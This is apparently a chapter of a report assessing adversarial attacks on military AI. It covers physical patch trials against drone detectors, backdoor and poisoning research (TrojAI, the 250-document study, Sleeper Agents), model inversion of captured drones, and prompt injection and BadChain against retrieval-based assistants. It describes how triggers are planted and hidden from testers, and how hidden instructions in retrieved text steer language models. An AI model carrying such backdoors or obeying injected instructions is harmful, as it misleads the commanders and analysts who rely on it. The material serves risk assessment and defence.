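Digital tests overstate how well an attack would work in most military settings, because the pattern reaches the model exactly as the computer produced it, unaffected by printing, mud, glare or distance. When RAND prepared for a drone trial, digital patches cut detection to nearly zero on three models, but the printed versions had much less effect in the trial itself. Digital tests can also misjudge which attack works best. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that strips laid around a car worked best on the computer, while a patch on the roof worked best outdoors.

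Selective publication probably also exaggerates how well attacks work. The RAND team reproduced many academic attacks but failed with others, and suspected that some published results were hand-picked. Other features of the experiments understate what an attacker could do. RAND's ladder used a single-step attack, although stronger ones exist, and its audio test used an attack designed for another task. A laboratory figure is therefore not a safe upper limit on what a competent enemy could do to the same model.

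The experiments also use few models, most of them old or small. RAND's ladder is based on one classifier, which the team kept simple so that it could train many copies quickly, and the 2026 aerial car study still starts from YOLOv3, a detector released in 2018. Zhang and colleagues warn that success rates vary from model to model and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the measurement on its production models. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the models nor the footage.

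## Laboratory experiments on poisoned training data and captured models

Evasion experiments start with a finished model. An attacker who can tamper with the training data, or with a component that the defender's contractor downloads, can plant a weakness of their choice before the model is built. An attacker who captures a drone gets its model and can study it for as long as they like.

### How a backdoor enters a model

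In the earlier example, a subcontractor adds pictures of launchers with an orange panel, labelled "bus", to a training set. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

Σ L(w, x, y) over the clean pictures + Σ L(w, x + t, y′) over the poisoned ones

Here t is the trigger, the orange panel, and y′ is the false label. A large network has enough spare capacity to make both sums small. Only the panel distinguishes the launchers labelled "bus" from the other launchers, so training strengthens the weights that respond to it. When a picture has no panel, those weights have nothing to respond to, and the model works like an unpoisoned one.

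An ordinary accuracy test measures only the first sum. Testers also cannot find the trigger by trying patterns, because a black-and-white patch ten pixels square has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, even before counting changes in colour, size or position.

The attacker can make accidental discovery even less likely. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how engineers built sabotaged models for TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The engineers also put the trigger on objects of other classes and left those labels correct, so that the model learned to err only when the trigger appeared on one class. A tester who photographed an ordinary truck with an orange panel would see the right answer. Other triggers worked only in one part of the picture or only in one colour, and some were a tint over the whole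 image. A trigger can also make an object detector miss an object, as when one TrojAI detector overlooked the only zebra in a herd that carried a patch but found the others.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) gives the example of a uniform that makes a self-driving car fail to detect anyone wearing it. In a military attack, the enemy's standard uniform would be too common to use as the trigger, but an armband issued only in war could work.

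A backdoor can also arrive in a component that someone else built. Contractors often start with a network already trained on a huge public collection of images, keep most of its weights, and train only the last layers on a few thousand military images. A saboteur can train the public network so that any picture with the trigger produces the same internal numbers as a picture of a bus. The contractor's new layers then classify it as a bus, even though every military image was clean and correctly labelled. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived this kind of reuse. However, the saboteur has to guess that the final task will include buses or another class that suits its purpose.

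Someone with access to the model's files can alter the weights or the network's structure directly, without poisoning the training data. Outsiders can tamper with some public image collections because the images are spread over many web domains. Reese and colleagues recount a 2023 conference talk in which Will Pearce showed that an attacker could buy an expired domain and replace the pictures there. According to the TrojAI software documentation, collections of around a billion items are impractical to clean or monitor.

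### What detection achieves now

In an early demonstration at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a researcher spent a few hours training a backdoor into a copy of a popular vision network. The network labelled people who wore the trigger as teddy bears. Mike Wolmetz, who managed the laboratory's research on human and machine intelligence, called the backdoor "completely undetectable, for now".

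TrojAI, which started in 2020, was a long effort to detect backdoored models. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. Research teams submitted software that inspected previously unseen models and estimated the probability that each had a backdoor. The main score is the chance that the software assigns a higher probability to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

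The teams settled on two methods for detecting backdoors, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has similar models, both clean and sabotaged, for comparison. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for a small change that produces the same wrong answer when applied to many different inputs. If a very small change is enough, a backdoor is likely. This method takes far more computing but worked better than weight analysis on larger models.

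| Models inspected | Round | Models in the test | Best trigger-inversion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

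The scores show that backdoors of the kinds tested can no longer be called undetectable. They do not measure progress over time, because the organisers tried to make later rounds harder.

A detector that scores above 0.9 in these tests could still give a buyer mostly false alarms. Half the models in the tests had backdoors, whereas an army would expect very few among the models it buys. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, then out of 1,000 models it flags nine of the ten with backdoors and 99 clean ones, so 11 alarms in 12 are false.

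The TrojAI teams had trouble with false alarms throughout, partly because clean models develop similar weaknesses on their own, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Whether a weakness was planted or natural matters for deciding whether to blame the supplier, but much less for safety, since an enemy can exploit a natural one just as well.

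The perfect result on language models needs the most caution because it may not extend to other kinds of backdoor. If six of the 12 models had backdoors, a detector that guessed would rank them perfectly only about once in 924 attempts, so the result was not luck. One of the winning methods, BAIT, also averaged 0.98 on a wider set of 125 models, most of which its inventors had prepared themselves. BAIT searches for the attacker's intended answer instead of the trigger. It tries each word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a planted sentence and checks whether the model continues along one fixed sentence with unusual confidence. The sabotaged models in the April 2024 round had been trained to produce such sentences. BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find if a backdoor made an intelligence assistant leave one brigade out of its summaries.

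The organisers had also included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time, although a saboteur who wants to hide 20 launchers may accept a trigger that works half the time. They later tried the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Weaker backdoors are not always harder to detect, however. In an earlier round on question-answering models, they had been almost as easy to detect as strong ones.

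Detectors tuned to one round often did badly on models from another, even when both rounds involved image classification. An army inspecting a one-off targeting model has no comparable sabotaged models on which to tune its detector. TrojAI did not cover speech models, AI agents or the largest language models, and Reese and colleagues regard today's large language models as an unsolved problem despite the perfect score.

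A model can be repaired after a backdoor is found, but no current method can guarantee that it is clean. In one TrojAI test on image classifiers, removing suspicious weights left the attack working 24 per cent of the time and cut accuracy on ordinary images to 71 per cent. A more elaborate method, which corrects the network's internal signals as it runs, left the attack working 7 per cent of the time, with accuracy at 96 per cent. But that method was trained on 288 similar models, half of them sabotaged, which is again more than most buyers have. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments on language models, which Reese and colleagues cite, safety training failed to remove a backdoor and sometimes hid it by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

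### The 250-document experiment

Language models learn from text collected across the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

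The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger models. The largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. According to the US trade site ExecutiveGov, the trigger was "sudo", a command that gives a computer user extra powers. The intended effect was harmless, as a poisoned model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

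The researchers measured success by comparing how improbable the model's text was, token by token, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale meant visibly garbled text. One hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Under the old assumption that an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the text, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

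The team ran two further experiments. In one, they resumed training a half-finished public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. In both, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data.

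ExecutiveGov reports the finding as true of a language model "of any size", which overstates the evidence. The researchers trained no model above 13 billion parameters from scratch, and the commercial models that armed forces buy are probably much larger. They also placed their documents directly in the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model and of little use to an enemy. Making a model misjudge a particular unit's strength would be more useful, but may take more examples. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at rates the researchers could not explain.

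The result transfers even less directly to a detector trained on an army's own drone footage. An enemy cannot post documents into that collection and would have to stage scenes or recruit an insider, and the study did not test image detectors. For military language models, the fine-tuning experiment is the more worrying one, because fine-tuning sets are small and a few contractors may write them. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker might infiltrate such contractors, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. Armed forces still have reason not to rely on dilution, because adding clean data did little to protect the model in these tests.

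### What a captured model gives away

A drone that recognises targets on board carries its model with it, and some drones come down on the wrong side of the front. The enemy can then attempt model inversion. The calculation resembles evasion, except that the attacker starts without a picture and builds one. In one common version, a generator network G, which has learned to produce realistic images, turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and the attacker searches for

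z* = the z that maximises s_c( G(z) )

where s_c is the captured model's score for class c. The picture G(z*) is the generator's nearest approach to what the model takes a "tank" to be. Repeating the search gives a set of pictures for each class.

It is hard to judge by eye how much such pictures reveal. In work sponsored by the US Military Academy, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) proposed an automatic test, described in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*. Their software inverts a model many times, uses a vision-language model to caption each picture, and calculates four percentages, which are averaged to give the model's risk score. They classify scores below 55 as low risk and scores above 65 as high risk.

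On a public set of ten everyday classes, such as cars and dogs, the older VGG16 network design was rated high risk, MobileNetV2 medium and ResNet50 low. Generating 100 pictures per class instead of ten added nothing. The team then tested a VGG16 model that sorted military vehicles into five classes: air defence, self-propelled artillery, tanks, and the BMP and BTR families of Soviet-designed armoured vehicles. In a second run, they made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the attacker had a generator and captioning tools tuned on the model's own training images.

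| Measure | What it counts | Standard tools | Tuned tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | Pictures that a separate classifier puts in the right class | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Feature loss | Correct class names inferred from the captions | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label loss | Correct class names matched to the pictures | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Model stealing loss | Original training images that a copy, trained on the pictures, labels correctly | 23.3% | 26.3% |
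| Average | | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Both averages fall in the low-risk band, but some of the figures they combine are much more informative than others. The quality loss score is near-perfect because the software keeps only pictures that the target model already classifies correctly, and Shumaker and colleagues concede that this measure does not capture what a picture really shows. The other three figures average 21 per cent with standard tools, about the same as guessing among five classes. The attempt to copy the model seems to have done more harm than good, since the separate classifier's score on test images fell from about 70 per cent to about 25 per cent after the team retrained it on the reconstructed pictures.

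This model's low leakage is not enough to conclude that military models in general leak little. It was right on only 70 per cent of test images, which Shumaker and colleagues say partly explains the low leakage, so a more accurate model may leak more. The risk ratings also depend on the captioning software. ResNet50 moved from low to just inside medium risk when the team changed it. The thresholds of 55 and 65 are not tied to any military harm.

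If an enemy captures a target-recognition drone, other ways of studying it are probably a more immediate concern than inversion. Its engineers can point the drone's camera at their own vehicles to see which ones it recognises, at what distance and under which nets. They can also learn the model's class names if the device stores them in readable form. If they extract the weights, they can compute white-box evasion attacks, which were the most damaging kind in RAND's small image test. Inversion is most useful when the training data is itself secret. Inverting a face-recognition model might reveal who is on a watch list, and inverting a model trained on satellite pictures might reveal which sites an intelligence service has been photographing.

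### Language models that read the enemy's text

Attackers can target decision-support systems built on language models after training, through the documents these systems retrieve. Many of the systems search a document collection for passages that match the user's question and add those passages to the prompt. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists this retrieval step, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, among the points where attackers insert poisoned material.

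To attack such a system by prompt injection, the enemy first writes an instruction into something the other side is likely to collect, such as a web page or a phone left behind in a trench. The search software must then retrieve that passage in answer to an officer's question, and the model must follow the instruction without anyone noticing. The harm depends largely on what the model can do. A model that can open files and send messages can leak secrets as well as distort a summary. ExecutiveGov describes civilian experiments in which hidden instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and let researchers take over a smart-home system. These experiments used commercial products and do not show how often the same attack would work on a military network with fewer outside connections.

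Attackers can also corrupt a model's answers through shared prompts. Reese and colleagues cite an attack called BadChain, which needs no access to the model's weights or training data. The attacker inserts a false reasoning step into the worked examples that users put in a prompt to show the model how to answer. When a trigger later appears in a question, the model repeats the false step. The attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time on GPT-4, a 2023 model, and models that reasoned better were more susceptible. Such an attack could spread through a headquarters where officers copy one another's prompt templates.

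An enemy can also try to influence AI models by publishing false information. ExecutiveGov describes a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found popular chatbots citing domains linked to the network. These citations are evidence that the chatbots encountered the material, but not that it led to any mistaken intelligence judgement.

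False reports also deceive human analysts, so only part of this danger counts towards marginal risk. An instruction hidden in white text on a white page counts in full, because a person would never see it. A false article counts only to the extent that the software is easier to deceive than the analyst it replaced. That could happen if a model treats 50 copies of one story as 50 confirmations, or if its summary omits the name of a website that an experienced analyst would have distrusted.

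### When several armies use the same model

Attackers need knowledge of the model they target, but this is less of an obstacle when anyone can rent or download it. The Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, and the Maven targeting system has used Claude. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that relying on commercial models opens more ways into military systems, because an enemy can study the public version of the model behind the military one. They add that attackers can recover training data and imitate a model's behaviour from its answers alone, and conclude that keeping weights secret does little for security.

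The first argument is strong. An enemy that wants to hide instructions in captured documents cannot see how the military assistant responds, but it can buy access to the commercial version and revise the text until the attack works there. The company that runs the service may notice these tests. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, the enemy can test attacks unobserved on its own computers and use the weights to calculate an attack instead of relying on trial and error.

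The conclusion about weights is too strong. A model trained on another model's answers only imitates it, and attacks developed on a substitute usually work less well against the real target. Military fine-tuning, private instructions and extra filters make the fielded model differ more from the public one. Published tests do not show how much more, because outsiders cannot query the military versions.

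In the invented launcher example, the expected marginal risk was only half an aircraft a month because the enemy had an even chance of lacking a good substitute model. If the brigade's detector is a lightly adapted open-weight model, the enemy almost certainly has a good substitute, and the expected marginal risk approaches one aircraft a month.

When allied forces use the same base model, an attack developed against one may also work on the others, and a device lost by one exposes the rest. A backdoor in a popular open-weight model could affect every force that uses it, including the saboteur's own. The saboteur's forces would know which trigger to avoid, but anyone else who discovered the trigger could use it against them.

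Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armed forces may need to insulate military AI from commercial models altogether. They point out that narrow models built for one military purpose can do that job better than a general one, which is plausible for recognising vehicles in radar images. Replacing a general language model this way seems harder, because few defence ministries could afford to train one of comparable quality. A ministry that did would still get much of its training text from the same public web.

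## Outdoor trials of physical attacks

An attacker who cannot access the image file has to place a pattern in the scene for the defender's camera to photograph. The pattern that reaches the model then differs from the one the attacker computed. Outdoor trials measure how much of the attack's effect remains in the field, which digital tests do not measure.

### What changes between a digital image and a real scene

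Distance does much of the damage. Suppose a camera with N pixels across its picture and a field of view of θ degrees looks straight down from height h. It records a pattern of width s with this many pixels across:

n = N × s / (2h × tan(θ/2))

To a camera with 1,920 pixels across and an assumed 70-degree field of view, a pattern 4 feet wide is about 55 pixels wide from 100 feet and about 14 from 400 feet. If the attacker computed the pattern as a grid of 160 by 160 pixels, the camera at 400 feet blends more than 100 of those into each pixel it records, which removes most of the detail that misleads the model.

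Viewing the pattern at an angle squeezes it in one direction. Sunlight changes its colours, and glare, dust and branches hide parts of it. Ink also cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) designs its patterns with that limit in mind. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that attack designs often neglect practical matters, such as how someone would fit a printed vinyl wrap to a vehicle.

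Attackers can prepare for such changes with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of computing a pattern for one picture, the software looks for

p* = the p that maximises the average of L( w, A(p, x, t), y )

Here p is the pattern, L the model's loss, w its weights and y the answer the attacker wants the model to get wrong. A pastes the pattern into image x after applying a random change t, such as a new size, rotation or brightness. The average is over many images and changes. The resulting pattern works moderately well across the range of conditions the attacker simulated, but it may not work outside that range.

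### RAND's Jeep trial

Zhang and colleagues at RAND drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from heights of 0 to 400 feet. The Jeep represented a valuable target that the enemy wants to hide. The team fixed patches printed on 4-foot squares of matte paper to its roof and laid other patches on the ground along its route. They shot 22 video sequences, mostly at 400 feet, and in some of them the drone swooped down towards the Jeep. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the technical details in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*.

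The team attacked three versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. They had retrained one on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars, and one on photographs of a Humvee taken from a low-flying drone. A fourth version without this retraining failed on overhead images even before any attack. The attacker had full knowledge of the models and the retraining images.

The researchers first pasted the patches into test images digitally. The table gives two scores for each detector, each from 0 to 100. Precision is mean average precision, the measure used in RAND's radar test, and both false boxes and missed objects lower it. Recall is the share of real objects that the model boxes, averaged over stricter and looser rules for how well a box must fit. The middle column gives scores for a patch of random pixels, which covers part of the image but contains no computed attack.

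| Detector retrained on | No patch (precision / recall) | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5 / 12 | 3 / 7 | 2 / 3 |
| Photographs from aircraft | 45 / 62 | 27 / 38 | 0 / 1 |
| Drone photographs of a Humvee | 71 / 77 | 71 / 76 | 2 / 73 |

These are the figures for the larger of two patch sizes. Zhang and colleagues summarise the digital results as a fall in detection rates to nearly zero on all three models, but they measure detection by precision. The recall column shows that the Humvee detector still boxed the Humvee almost as often as before. Its precision collapsed because the patch made it draw many false boxes, so against that model even the digital patch worked as a decoy. The patch did hide cars from the detector trained on photographs taken from aircraft, although a random patch of the same size caused a good part of the same loss just by covering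 the cars.

The two accounts disagree. Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues reported later the same year that patches interfered with the models at low altitude, but not above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. In their example from 100 feet, the model recognised the Jeep as two objects. The disagreement may lie in what counts as success, since a Jeep detected twice is not hidden. Neither account gives the share of frames affected, and nobody filmed the Jeep with a pattern on its roof that had not been computed to fool the model, which might also have caused it to detect two objects. The 100-foot figure is therefore the upper limit of a weak effect and does not show that patches hide vehicles below that height.

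Hartnett and colleagues ran several checks to find the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced false detections, so printing alone had not ruined them. A patch pasted digitally into a frame of the desert footage also worked, which ruled out the scenery. The remaining possible causes were scale and lighting. In a purely digital test, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5 per cent of its size made the attack fail completely.

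The patches had to work despite a far larger change than that. In satellite images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a patch of 160 by 160 pixels would be 48 metres wide on the ground. The team printed it about 40 times smaller. They had designed one patch to work at anywhere from half its size to double, and it did no better outdoors. But with the lens assumed above, the printed patch would appear within that size range only when the drone flew below about 70 feet, and most of the footage was shot from much higher.

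The test was hard, but the attack was also weak. The team used one published method and, except for that one patch, did not rehearse changing conditions, a step the method's inventors had designed for physical use. The satellite detector was weak too. It scored 5 for precision on its own test images, compared with 28 for the winner of a public competition, and it often mistook the Jeep for a building. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that even a much richer attacker would struggle to make patches that work in a wide range of conditions, but they call this a conjecture.

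Zhang and colleagues recommend that defenders exploit the problem of scale by enlarging and shrinking each image, running detectors suited to different sizes and combining the results. A patch then has to work at every size to succeed. This multiplies the computing needed for each frame, which matters little at a ground station but a good deal on a small drone.

### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

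Zhang and colleagues also argue that video protects the defender even against a nearly perfect patch. If a patch succeeds in a share p of frames and the camera records f frames a second, the average time between correct detections is

T = 1 / ( f × (1 − p) )

With an assumed success rate (p) of 0.99 and a frame rate (f) of 30 frames per second, T is 1 / (30 × 0.01), or about 3.3 seconds. They consider this enough for clever software to track the vehicle accurately. The figure was calculated, not measured from the drone's footage.

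The second assumption, stated in a note to their study, is that errors are uncorrelated from frame to frame. In real footage, the height, angle and light hardly change between frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart, so a patch that worked in one frame will probably work in the next. The rows below show the effect in a simple case, where all frames within a certain period share the same outcome and the patch still succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

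| Period in which frames share an outcome | Average time per correct detection period | Chance of any correct detection in a one-minute pass |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | Over 99.99% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 6% |
| The whole minute | 100 minutes | 1% |

Independent detections might not produce a track either. Tracking software usually ignores a box that appears in only one frame, because clean video produces them too. If the software requires three detections in five consecutive frames, and each frame has an independent 1 per cent chance of a detection, it would start a track about once every hour and a half. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second also travels 33 metres between detections 3.3 seconds apart, so the software could confuse it with other traffic.

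The argument still holds in a different form. No outdoor trial described here came near 99 per cent, and a drone does not hover in one spot for long. As it circles, the angle, the light and the size of the vehicle in the picture all change, so a patch that fails from some directions will fail for seconds at a time. This gives a tracker the consecutive detections it needs. The defender's protection depends on how varied the views are, because 100 frames from the same spot add little to the first.

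### Size, concealment and viewing angle

Two studies from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory measured separately how size and angle affect how well patches work. Both used software to paste patches into images, so neither was an outdoor trial. The attacks used full knowledge of an ordinary image classifier's weights to try to force a chosen wrong label. These conditions favour the attacker, and the results show how much size and angle alone limit a patch, before weather and ink reduce its effectiveness further.

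Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, found that an adversarial patch's size affected its success more than its rotation or position did. Success dropped sharply when the patch's side was less than 30 per cent of the image's, or less than 9 per cent of the area for a square image. Patches computed at large sizes kept more of their effect when shrunk than small ones did when enlarged. The patch's position in the image made little difference, so an attacker does not need to find the best one.

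Success depended heavily on the label the attacker chose. With random placement, patches succeeded about 95 per cent of the time for the 15 easiest labels and 35 per cent for the 15 hardest. An enemy who only needs a launcher to be mistaken for something else can choose an easy label.

A patch large enough to work is also easy for a person to notice. Fendley and colleagues tried to soften this conflict with semi-transparent patches. Their software adjusted both the pattern and the opacity of every point in it, so as to minimise

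(failure to produce the chosen label) + γ × (average opacity)²

where γ sets how much the attacker cares about concealment. At the same average opacity, large faint patches fooled the classifier more often than small solid ones. But average opacity says little about what an analyst would notice, as the team acknowledge, and a faint pattern covering a whole truck might look stranger than a small sticker.

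In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) rotated an adversarial patch away from a simulated camera. The attack's success rate fell steeply once the patch was about 60 degrees off axis, and in almost every case reached zero by 70 degrees. A flat pattern's visible width shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to half at 60 degrees and about a third at 70. Computing patches over a wider range of angles made attacks more successful at smaller angles but did not remove this limit.

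The angle limit determines how far away a drone can be before a patch on a flat roof stops working. A drone at height h and ground distance d views the roof from arctan(d/h) degrees off axis. The angle passes 60 degrees when d is 1.7 times h, and 70 degrees when d is 2.7 times h. At a height of 100 metres, a drone more than about 275 metres away along the ground would therefore see the vehicle, but the roof patch would not work. Zhang and colleagues describe a more typical reconnaissance aircraft, at 25,000 feet and 250 kilometres away, which would view the roof from about 88 degrees off axis. Patterns on the vehicle's sides would face that aircraft better but would be useless against a drone overhead, so an enemy worried about both needs several patterns.

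### Trials from 2026

Newer trials suggest that patches can work from above 100 feet. Woo and Lee filmed cars from a building at a height of about 40 metres (130 feet) and from a drone at about 60 metres (200 feet). They printed the patterns on heavy coated paper, laid them on the roof or around the car, and recorded parked and moving cars in sun and shade. Such heights need not defeat a patch because, by the formula for n, doubling the pattern's width or the number of camera pixels across the same view doubles the height at which the pattern spans the same number of pixels.

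In their results, patches are still much weaker outdoors than on a computer, a gap that *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* describes as large. The paper also cites an earlier trial in which patches on and near cars did fool an overhead detector in the physical world. Woo and Lee scored their patches by the detector's objectness, its confidence that a box contains an object of any kind. A drop in objectness hides a car only if the value falls below the threshold at which the software reports a detection. An army that sets a low threshold is therefore harder to hide from, but it has to accept more false alarms.

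Attackers need different materials to fool thermal cameras. A thermal camera records how much infrared radiation a surface gives off, so it may not detect coloured ink that fools an ordinary camera. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists earlier attacks that used small bulbs and special clothing to alter a person's heat image. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tests a reusable patch outdoors against pedestrian detectors, using a camera that records 384 by 288 pixels.

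The people in these thermal tests are close to the camera. *Thermal Topology Collapse* trains its detectors only on pedestrians taller than 120 pixels, because results on very small figures are unstable. On the camera used outdoors, a person 120 pixels tall fills more than 40 per cent of the picture's height. A soldier seen from a surveillance drone may be only a dozen pixels tall, so the experiment is more relevant to a guard post or a drone in its final approach than to aerial surveillance.

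These trials loosen RAND's limit on height but not its limits on size and angle. They used cars and pedestrians, whereas an air-defence launcher has a much larger surface for a printed pattern. A launcher is also more likely to be in woods or under a net, which would obscure both it and the pattern from the camera.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

Simple disguises sometimes work better than computed ones. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, the former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre describes a detection system from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Business Insider, engineers spent six days training it with a team of US Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach and touch the robot, which stood in a traffic circle, without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind fir branches. Task & Purpose's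 *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* links the system to Squad X, a DARPA programme to improve infantry squads' awareness of their surroundings.

The story of Marines fooling a DARPA robot is only anecdotal evidence. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reproduces the passage, which attributes the story to a man called Phil. The press accounts don't give detection rates, a description of the model or the number of failed attempts. People also repeat the story because it is funny, and they would have forgotten a test in which the robot detected all eight Marines.

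The account is still plausible because the mechanism is familiar. A detector trained on pictures of Marines walking upright learns to recognise that appearance, and a moving box resembles nothing in those pictures. The Marines needed no substitute model, printer or knowledge of gradients. Any human sentry would have noticed the box, so the whole effect counts towards marginal risk. The engineers could probably fix this weakness easily by filming more Marines under boxes, but they would have to guess which disguises people would try next.

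### High-flying sensors and close-range seekers

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their evidence that physical patches are impractical. The attacker doesn't control the height or angle of the defender's camera. To work against a satellite or high-flying aircraft, the patch has to be enormous. At 30 centimetres per pixel, RAND's larger pattern, which is 320 pixels wide, would need a square 96 metres across, bigger than a football field. Only a fixed site could use it, and the attacker would have to repaint it each time the defender noticed it and retrained the model. Nets and decoys, which armies already use in war, have none of these drawbacks. The argument is convincing for high-altitude surveillance.

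The argument is less convincing for small drones, because each camera pixel covers less ground when they fly low. If each pixel covers 2 centimetres, a pattern 160 pixels wide would be 3.2 metres wide and fit on a large truck. Drones that search for targets at treetop height, and the seekers that guide weapons in their last moments of flight, operate close enough for a camera to resolve such a pattern. Their onboard models also tend to be small, and Hartnett and colleagues did not include small models in the trial.

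The number of weapons that patches could affect depends on how many use software rather than people to aim. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk given after a visit to Ukraine, Scharre (2024) said that both sides relied heavily on drones but that people still piloted most of them remotely. A patch designed to fool software does not mislead a pilot watching the video. However, the pilot needs a radio link, and the more often jamming cuts it, the more reason armies have to let the drone recognise its target without the pilot.

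Even then, the patch may become legible too late. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second towards a launcher whose patch starts to work at 30 metres. By then the drone has tracked the launcher all the way in and is 1.5 seconds from impact. If it holds its course when the detector loses the target, it will still hit a parked launcher. A vehicle driving at 10 metres a second would move 15 metres in that time and might escape. The patch is more useful against a drone that is still searching at low altitude, because it can prevent the first detection. Of the footage in these trials, RAND's swooping shots most closely resembled an attack run. The patches failed in those shots too, though the detectors were mostly suited to other distances.

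Against close-range drones, it is also less clear how adversarial patterns compare with ordinary camouflage. A crew has to take down a camouflage net before driving away, but a printed wrap stays on the vehicle and might still work while it moves. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch deserves attention only if it does at least about as well as plain camouflage or decoys, but their project was too limited in scope to test those alternatives. A proper comparison would need a wrapped vehicle, an identical one in standard paint and a drone carrying the kind of detector the enemy uses. An army can stage the flights with its own equipment, but unless it has captured an enemy detector, it has to guess what kind to use.

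## Cases from exercises, wars and accidents

A trial with a Jeep and a drone leaves out the enemy's choices, the defender's other sensors and the commander who acts on the result. Exercises, wars and accidents include some or all of these, but nobody designs them to answer an assessor's questions. For each case, the assessor has to work out whether a learned model was involved and whether anyone deceived it.

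### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

At Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert, a Blue Force fired on a Red Force's artillery at night and appeared to destroy battery after battery. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and told Blue it had already lost more than half its fire units. In Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the Red commander explains that he had spread decoy guns over the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook these for real batteries, and Blue gave away its firing positions by shooting at them.

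The winning commander attributed Blue's error to deception. The software's contribution is less clear, because "AI-assisted" could mean that a model found the guns or only that it ranked targets people had found. An imitated signature is also in the sensor data before any model processes it, so human analysts might have fired at the same decoys. The case therefore shows that decoys can beat a force that uses AI, but not how much the AI added to the risk. The controllers could have estimated this by repeating the night's exercise with people doing the software's work.

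The exercise is still useful evidence about decoys, which RAND's study left out. False launchers wasted analysts' time in the earlier invented example, but at Zhurihe Blue lost its guns because firing at decoys revealed their positions. The faster a force acts on what its software reports, the more an enemy can gain from decoys in this way. But umpires decided the losses, and in a real battle Red Force would have had to find and hit the exposed guns.

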